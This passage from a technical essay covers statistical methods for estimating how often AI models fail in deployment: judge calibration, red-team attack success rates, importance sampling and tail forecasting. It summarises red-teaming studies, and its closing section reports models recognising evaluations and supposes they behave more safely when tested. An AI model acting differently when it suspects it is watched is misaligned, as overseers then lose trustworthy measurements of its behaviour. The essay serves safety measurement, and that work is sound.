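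The Rogan-Gladen formula is the same as before, but the error rates now come from the calibration sample and have errors of their own. For a small prevalence, its variance is about

(Var(q̂) + θ² Var(ê) + Var(f̂)) / (e − f)²

In the version of the running example with 0.1% false marks, the standard error was 53 failures per 100,000 when the analyst knew e and f exactly. Measuring f on 10,000 harmless outputs contributes a standard error of 138 per 100,000, and measuring e on 100 failures contributes 37. The combined standard error is about 152 per 100,000, compared with a true rate of 200. Reducing the error from f to 20 per 100,000 would require measuring it on roughly 475,000 harmless outputs, more than the audit contains.

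PPI starts with the judge's rate and adds the average difference between the human and judge labels in the calibration sample. If the judge makes no false marks, this difference is the share of outputs that people mark and the judge misses. In that case, PPI does the same thing as reviewing a random sample of the blanks, since both methods count the recorded failures and add an estimate of the missed ones.

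PPI++ chooses λ to minimize the variance of its estimate. When the judge's labels are worthless, λ is near zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. But analysts usually estimate λ from the covariance between human and judge labels. If the calibration sample contains no failures, both ĥ and λ are zero, so PPI++ gives a prevalence of zero even if the judge marked 46 outputs as failures and people confirmed every one. At a prevalence of 0.2%, about 13% of calibration samples of 1,000 outputs contain no failures.

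Chen and colleagues compared these methods on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. They used 10% of the human choices, between 41 and 49 per pair of models, to correct two LLM judges. The average 90% interval for a model's win rate was 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI, and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen, which at the upper end excludes almost no possible win rate. Without correction, the judges' intervals in some cases never contained the true win rate.

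These results don't carry over to rare failures. The true win rates were close to 50%, and the lowest prevalence in Chen and colleagues' simulations was 10%, which is 50 times the rate in the running example. How much a judge can help depends on the squared correlation between its labels and the human ones:

ρ² = (e − f)² θ(1 − θ) / (q(1 − q)), where q = eθ + f(1 − θ)

Even with unlimited judge labels, PPI++ can save at most a share ρ² of the human reviews in large samples.

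| Judge's sensitivity | False marks among harmless outputs | Largest saving at 50% prevalence | Largest saving at 0.2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 64% | 1% |
| 90% | 1% | 80% | 14% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 82% | 58% |
| 23% | 0% | 13% | 23% |

A judge that is right 90% of the time can replace most human reviews when half of the outputs are harmful, but almost none when one in 500 is. The last row describes the auditors in the running example. When there are no false marks and failures are rare, the share of human reviews saved is about equal to the propensity.

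Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to get more out of a small calibration sample by limiting the values that the judge's error rates can take. Their method finds the values of θ, e and f that maximize

n₁₁ log(θe) + n₁₀ log(θ(1 − e)) + n₀₁ log((1 − θ)f) + n₀₀ log((1 − θ)(1 − f)) + k₁ log q + k₀ log(1 − q)

Here n₁₁ counts the calibration outputs that both people and the judge marked, n₁₀ those that only people marked, n₀₁ those that only the judge marked, and n₀₀ those that neither marked. The judge marked k₁ of the remaining outputs and left k₀ unmarked. Without limits on e and f, this is ordinary maximum likelihood, which Chen and colleagues prove is as precise as PPI++ in large samples. Shen and colleagues calculate 75% intervals for e and f from the calibration sample and search only within them.

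They estimated how often the model Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers, using Llama-3.3-70B as the judge. The limits reduced the mean squared error by around 9% compared with the best existing methods. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced it by over 30% when human labels were scarce. Grouping makes sense if the judge's confidence is lower on the failures it misses, but it would help much less with subtle failures that the judge labels harmless with high confidence.

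Their main simulations had failure rates of 40% to 60%, but they also tried 1%. At that rate, with a judge that was right 99% of the time, the corrected estimate had a root-mean-square error of 7.7 percentage points with 100 human labels and 12 points with 25. The judge's uncorrected marks would have given a rate of about 2%, off by only one point. The average corrected estimate was also about 2%, so a few wildly high estimates probably caused most of the error.

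At a failure rate of 1%, 78% of samples of 25 outputs contain no failures, so they provide no information about e. That leaves only the starting assumption that every value of e is equally likely. The permitted limits are then the middle 75% of that range, from 12.5% to 87.5%, which excludes the judge's true sensitivity of 99%. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method has trouble when the human sample contains few examples of one class.

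They also show that when failures are rare, a wrong limit on f biases the estimate more than a wrong limit on e. For small errors, the ratio of the two effects is (1 − θ)/θ, where θ is the prevalence, so at a prevalence of 0.2% an error of one percentage point in f has 499 times the effect of the same error in e. As the samples grow, this bias remains but the gain in precision from the limits disappears. Limits of this kind therefore suit small samples of fairly common failures better than audits of rare ones.

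### Calibration from another model

Human reviews of one model's outputs would be much cheaper if they could also correct the judge's labels for the next model. The Rogan-Gladen formula allows this if e and f stay the same. PPI++ seems to avoid the assumption, but Fiedler shows that it can't. Suppose people have labelled outputs from model C, and the analyst wants the rate for model A. If the judge has the same error rates for both, its rates differ by

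q_A − q_C = (e − f)(θ_A − θ_C)

PPI++ is therefore unbiased for model A only if λ is 1/(e − f), which turns it into the Rogan-Gladen formula. It then loses its main advantage, because λ grows without limit as the judge gets worse.

Fiedler's biology questions show how wrong a corrected estimate can be. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. But with Mistral Large as the judge and the same error rates assumed for both models, the corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. Giving each model its own error rates produced an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, too wide to show which model was more accurate. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, and its interval of 6 to 24 points still excluded the true value.

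Fiedler recommends comparing e − f for the two models before sharing calibration data. In biology, the values differed enough to be a clear reason not to share. In mathematics, the values were statistically compatible and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind with both judges. Comparing error rates can therefore rule out sharing but can't show that it is safe. An audit team that wants a reliable rate for a new model should expect to collect a new calibration sample.

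### Planting failures in the queue

Measuring the propensity with planted failures takes far less work. If the auditors record x of k planted failures, the estimated propensity is x/k, and its relative standard error is √((1 − e)/(k e)), where e is the true propensity. Measuring a propensity of 0.23 with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 335 planted failures, compared with tens of thousands of re-reviews. For the subtle failures alone, which have a propensity of 0.05, it takes 1,900 planted failures.

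The low estimate of the effort needed assumes that planted failures are as hard to notice as natural ones. Planting 335 failures also raises the number in the batch from 200 to 535. Reviewers who see more failures may become more watchful, which would make the measured propensity higher than on an ordinary day.

Pinterest's gold sets, which are items that policy experts have labelled in advance, work in a similar way. Dobi and colleagues use them to compare labellers in two policy areas. Their results for recall, in percentage points relative to a single trained human reviewer, are:

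| Labeller | Policy area A | Policy area B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three human reviews | +3.3 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +8.2 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning setting | −8.0 | −7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −4.1 |
| Majority of three LLM labels | −5.0 | −0.4 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was 14 points behind the human reviewer in one area and four behind in the other, but only the prompt for area A had been tuned to reduce false marks. A propensity measured on one kind of violation with one prompt is a poor guide to another. Pinterest withholds the absolute recall figures, so a propensity to divide by can't be calculated from the table.

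Failures that models produced, like Dong's defective programs and the failed patches in Li's study, are more realistic than invented ones. But the share of failures that Li's judges caught varied widely between agents, so failures from one model can misrepresent those of another. Both studies also relied on tests to identify the failures, which leaves out any fault that nobody wrote a test for.

A calibration sample can supply better material. The failures that re-reviewers find are natural, but on their own they are too hard, because the first auditors missed all of them. In the running example, their average propensity is 0.17, compared with 0.44 for the recorded failures. Combining the two groups in their estimated proportions, 154 missed to 46 recorded, gives the correct average of 0.23. A team with one good calibration sample can therefore build a realistic set for testing new auditors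 of the same model.

Re-review can also show whether planted failures are too easy to catch. Suppose four in five planted failures are overt and the measured propensity is 0.41. The 46 records would then imply 66 missed failures, and a random review of 10,000 unmarked outputs should find about seven. It would instead find about 15, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. A review of 2,000 outputs would find about three failures where one was expected, and chance could easily explain that difference.

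### What better reviewers still miss

These calculations all treat the better reviewers as perfect. Suppose instead that they catch 90% of the overt failures in their sample and half of the subtle ones. They can then detect only 93 of the 154 missed failures, so the estimated total approaches 139 instead of 200 as the sample grows. If no reviewer looks up citations, answers that cite nonexistent guidelines will be missing from the estimate even if the re-reviewers read every output.

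The better reviewers can also mark harmless outputs by mistake, so someone needs to check each find before the analyst multiplies it by N/n.

Even experts' labels depend on the review procedure. On Pinterest's gold sets, the majority of three human reviews caught about three percentage points more of the violations than a single review did, so a calibration sample with one reviewer per item would have been a less sensitive standard.

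It can therefore be better to review fewer outputs more thoroughly. With 39,300 reviews by the imperfect reviewers above, the estimate is too low by 61 on average, and its standard error of 12 does not include this bias. Suppose a thorough review, in which someone runs the code, checks the dose and looks up the citations, catches everything but costs ten times as much. About 4,000 thorough reviews would cost roughly the same in total and give an estimate with a standard error of 61. The typical error is the same size, but the interval from thorough reviews reflects it, and more thorough reviews would reduce it.

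## Can red-team results be converted into a rate for ordinary use?

In the running example, reviewers who reread unmarked outputs at random find one missed failure in every 649. A red team finds failures much faster because it chooses inputs that may cause harm. Converting its results into a prevalence would save a great deal of work, but the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, describes the attacks the team chose rather than ordinary use.

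### Who attacked, and how often they tried

A dataset from the AI company Anthropic shows how much an attack success rate can depend on a few people. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues hired 324 US crowdworkers to make chatbots behave badly. The workers made 38,961 attacks and rated about 35% of them as successful. Roughly 50 people, about 15% of the workers, made about 80% of the attacks. Some of them saved time by reusing a template that asked for an insulting term starting with a given letter. One of the 12 models received 46% of the attacks because the researchers needed training data from it.

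The 35% is an average over this mix of people, tactics and models. Comparisons between the models are more reliable, because the main results barely changed when Ganguli and colleagues adjusted for the most prolific and most skilled attackers. An attempt in this dataset also includes more than one output. The workers saw two answers at every turn, chose the more harmful one and usually continued for up to four turns, so each attempt gave the model several chances to fail.

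The number of attempts can affect an attack's success rate more than the attack method does. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that an attack success rate estimates a probability, which researchers should define before they compare rates. The definition has to cover the attacker's goals and how common each one is, what the attacker may do, and what counts as success. They discuss a paper that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two attack methods on the same model. The first method produced 392 answers per harmful request and submitted the most promising one for judgment, while the second produced only one. If each try has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one in 392 tries is 98%.

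Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, with a setting that makes answers more random. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests with a single try, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but repeating a plain request seems to raise the percentage almost as much as the best jailbreak did.

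An analyst can't calculate the rate of harmful single answers from a best-of-many rate. Suppose the attack success rate is 10%, meaning that 10% of requests get at least one harmful answer in 392 tries. If those requests get a harmful answer on every try and the others never do, 10% of single answers are harmful. If every request has the same small chance of getting a harmful answer on each try, that chance is 0.027%. The single-answer rates in these two cases differ by a factor of about 370.

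### Changing the weights

Suppose the red team does report single-answer failure rates, separately for each kind of input. Let w_k be the share of kind k in ordinary use and F_k its failure rate. The prevalence is then

θ = Σ w_k F_k

The red team's overall rate is the same sum with the red team's shares in place of w_k. The invented figures below are for a different model from the one in the running example, and its red team made 1,000 attempts.

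| Kind of input | Share of red-team attempts | Share of ordinary use | Failure rate | Adds to red-team rate | Adds to ordinary rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful requests | 50% | 0.02% | 50% | 25% | 0.01% |
| Open harmful requests | 50% | 0.2% | 10% | 5% | 0.02% |
| Everyday requests | 0% | 99.78% | 0.05% | 0% | 0.05% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | – | 30% | 0.08% |

The red team's rate is 30% and the ordinary rate is 0.08%, but the ratio between them, 375, can't be used as a conversion factor because it depends on the red team's mix of requests. If the red team spent 80% of its attempts on disguised requests instead of half, its rate would rise to 42% with no change in the model or its users.

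Reweighting requires the share of each kind of input in ordinary use and some testing of every kind that occurs there, and a red team doesn't normally supply either. This red team never tried everyday requests, so the analyst has no failure rate for them. Adding up the other two rows gives 0.03%, less than half of the true rate. A million more attacks of the same two kinds would still give 0.03%, because everyday requests would still add nothing to the sum. At best, the partial sum is a lower limit on the ordinary rate.

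The Anthropic data have gaps of this sort. The models' training data included Python code, but Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that asked for harmful programs. The dataset also lacked attacks that asked a model to play a malevolent character, though the researchers had found in informal tests that such requests could produce offensive text. Reweighting the 38,961 attacks cannot show how often either kind of request succeeds.

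A small sample isn't enough to fill in the missing row for everyday requests. If the red team tried 100 of them, the expected number of failures would be 0.05, and it would almost certainly see none. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, which is 60 times the true figure. Measuring that rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 200,000 requests, as many as it would have taken without a red team. The red team can, with relatively few tests, precisely measure the failure rate for rare and dangerous kinds of input, which account for 0.03 percentage points of the 0.08% overall rate.

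The shares are also hard to measure. To estimate a share of 0.02% to within 10%, an analyst needs about 100 examples, which means sorting about 500,000 conversations. If a classifier wrongly labels 0.1% of everyday requests as disguised harmful ones, the estimated share of disguised harmful requests rises from 0.02% to 0.12%, and the estimated prevalence rises from 0.08% to 0.13%.

### Different wordings, different failure rates

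The sum also assumes that the model fails as often on users' inputs of a given kind as on the red team's. This is doubtful because the probability of a harmful answer can depend heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had the chatbot Grok-3 reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective, and the probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording.

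Any sensible list of kinds would put these two wordings in the same row. A red team that keeps the wordings that work will measure a rate close to the 28%, but users may mostly write the other wordings. Splitting the rows further helps only if the analyst knows which features of the wording matter, and each extra row needs its own share and tests.

The attack set may also contain requests that aren't harmful. The 160 requests above came with labels for the usage policies they supposedly broke. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two clearly allowed requests. A helpful answer to an allowed request would count as a successful attack.

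Even with good requests, the judge's errors carry over into the weighted sum. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail half of the time, and the judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly. But the mix of missed failures and false alarms differs between the systems, so their measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. If the judge misses failures that are hard to notice, the weights do not correct that bias.

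### Testing a conversion against real traffic

OpenAI has tried a conversion that doesn't need the shares. Its "challenging prompts" are real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues used data from earlier GPT-5 models to fit a straight line, on logarithmic scales, relating the failure rate on these prompts to the rate in production traffic. They fitted a separate line for each of nine categories of disallowed content, used it to predict GPT-5.4's production rate, and compared this with a prediction from replaying a random sample of ordinary conversations.

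Replaying was closer to the real rate in six of the nine categories, including all four whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Across several releases, it predicted the direction of such changes correctly 92% of the time, against 54% for the challenging prompts, which is barely better than chance. The fitted lines were based on very few earlier models, so more releases might improve them. But they work only while the relation between challenging prompts and ordinary traffic stays the same, and a new model can change it.

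The replay method also has weaknesses. Averaged over all 20 categories of misbehaviour, it did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as the previous model. It predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 messages, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the production software, which they expect they can fix.

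OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 and says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. OpenAI still relies on red teams and other targeted tests for rarer failures, where a reliable way to convert red-team results into a rate would be most valuable.

### Weights that a model can calculate

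Importance sampling deliberately draws inputs from a distribution other than the one of interest, then corrects exactly for the difference. If p(x) is the probability of drawing input x in ordinary use and q(x) is its probability in the test, each failure is weighted by p(x)/q(x). This is reweighting with a separate row for every possible input, and it has the same limitation, since q(x) must be above zero wherever a failure can occur.

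The difference is where the weights come from. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used random text drawn according to a fixed recipe, so they could calculate p(x) for any input. They estimated how often small language models would choose particular next words whose probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. With about 65,000 runs, ordinary sampling would almost never have produced one of these words, but importance sampling gave useful estimates and tended to beat methods that extrapolate from a model's internal activity.

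No method exists for converting red-team results into a rate for ordinary chatbot use, because nobody can calculate the probability that the next user will type a particular jailbreak or the probability that a red team would have thought of it.

Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a distribution of prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) turn random numbers into strings of words by a fixed rule, then estimate how often these prompts trigger extremely long or repetitive answers. They calculate a small probability as the product of larger ones. If a tenth of prompts pass a first threshold of severity, a tenth of those pass a second, and 30% of those pass the final one, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. This lets them estimate the probability of rare events with as few as 200 prompts. But they warn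 that the results are reference measures for comparing models and don't estimate prevalence in deployment.

Importance sampling is more practical for the answers to a single prompt, because a language model assigns a probability to everything it writes. Angell and colleagues draw k answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. Their estimate of the probability of a harmful answer to prompt c is

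Q̂(c) = (1/k) Σ [p(x_i | c) / q(x_i | c)] h(x_i, c)

Here p is the original model's probability of answer x_i, q is the altered model's, and h is 1 if an LLM judge calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the altered model gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and each is 2,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. Then 500 samples contain about 100 harmful answers, each with a weight of 1/2,000, and the estimate is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers.

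In tests presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, the method matched estimates from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rise from 1.6% to 74.0% of requests doesn't show how often each request gets a harmful answer, because the 74.0% is a best-of-many rate over 10,000 samples. It would be the same if each of those requests got one harmful answer in 10,000, which makes 0.0074% of all answers harmful, or if they got only harmful answers. Estimating Q(c) for each request distinguishes between these cases.

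The choice of measure can affect which model looks safer. Like Llama, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests on the first try, but its share after 10,000 samples was 63.9%, ten percentage points below Llama's.

The weights correct only for the use of an altered model, so they don't recover harmful answers that the judge misses. If the judge recognizes half of all harmful answers, the estimate approaches half the true probability. The brute-force estimate uses the same judge and has the same error, so the close match between the two isn't evidence that the judge catches every harmful answer. The method also requires access to the model's internal parameters, which outside auditors often lack. And an analyst who knows Q(c) for 313 harmful requests still doesn't know how often users make them. Angell and colleagues leave extending the method to everyday prompts for future work.

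A later method needed even fewer samples on one small model, Qwen 3 4B. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend a model with a less safe variant, measure the failure rate at blends where failures are common, and extend the trend to the original model. This matched ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers and beat importance sampling. The test measured how well the method separated prompts that produced at least one harmful answer in 100,000 from prompts that produced none. A method can rank prompts well and still give the wrong rates, so the result is weaker evidence that the method can estimate prevalence. Pernice and Aranguri also acknowledge that the straight-line trend they rely on may not hold elsewhere.

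### Forecasting from near misses

Even when a test produces no failures, some prompts may have come closer to causing one than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these near misses to forecast what will happen with many more prompts. They measure each prompt's probability p of producing the harmful behaviour and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score often falls along a straight line. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher scores.

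For example, suppose the top 1% of prompts have a p of at least 0.0001, and the top 0.1% have at least 0.01. Then −log p halves each time the prompts become ten times rarer. If this pattern continues, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a p of about 0.1, and the worst in 100,000 about 0.32. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would probably have shown nothing alarming.

Jones and colleagues tried this on model-written requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the real figure 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecast was too low in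 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

These experiments assume that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution. If a red team wrote the test prompts, the line forecasts what would happen if the same team kept writing prompts. The highest p is also a different quantity from prevalence, which is the average of p over everything users ask.

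Later tests have had mixed results. Angell and colleagues used their own estimates of Q(c) for 30% of the reworded requests and accurately predicted the worst case among the other 70%. The test was easy, though, because the random split put versions of the same requests in both groups, and the second group was only about twice as large as the first.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) got much worse results with real user prompts in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They took WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. Jones and colleagues' method under-predicted the highest probabilities for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, Schwarzer and Niekum extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

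They trace such errors to the assumptions that the tail stays straight well beyond the observed scores and that the test includes the kinds of prompt that will turn out to be the worst. A kind that makes up one prompt in 10,000 will probably be absent from a test of 250 but appear many times in a deployment of a million, and the line contains no information about it. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest retraining the model so that its tail is easier to forecast, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. That may help a developer, but an auditor has to assess the model as it is.

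### When the model suspects a test

Every method that applies a failure rate from testing to ordinary use assumes that the model behaves the same way in both, but models can often tell when they are being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label conversations as tests or real use, and it labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations from each group of traditional evaluations as tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, which is a strong argument for replaying real traffic.

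The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. The model mentioned this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so a transcript with no mention of a test is only weak evidence that the model didn't suspect one.

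A model may refuse more often when its inputs look like a test. If that happened in the three-row example, and the failure rate for open harmful requests were 20% in ordinary use instead of the measured 10%, the overall rate for ordinary use would be 0.10% instead of 0.08%. Reweighting can't correct this error because it changes only the shares of the inputs, not the measured failure rates.
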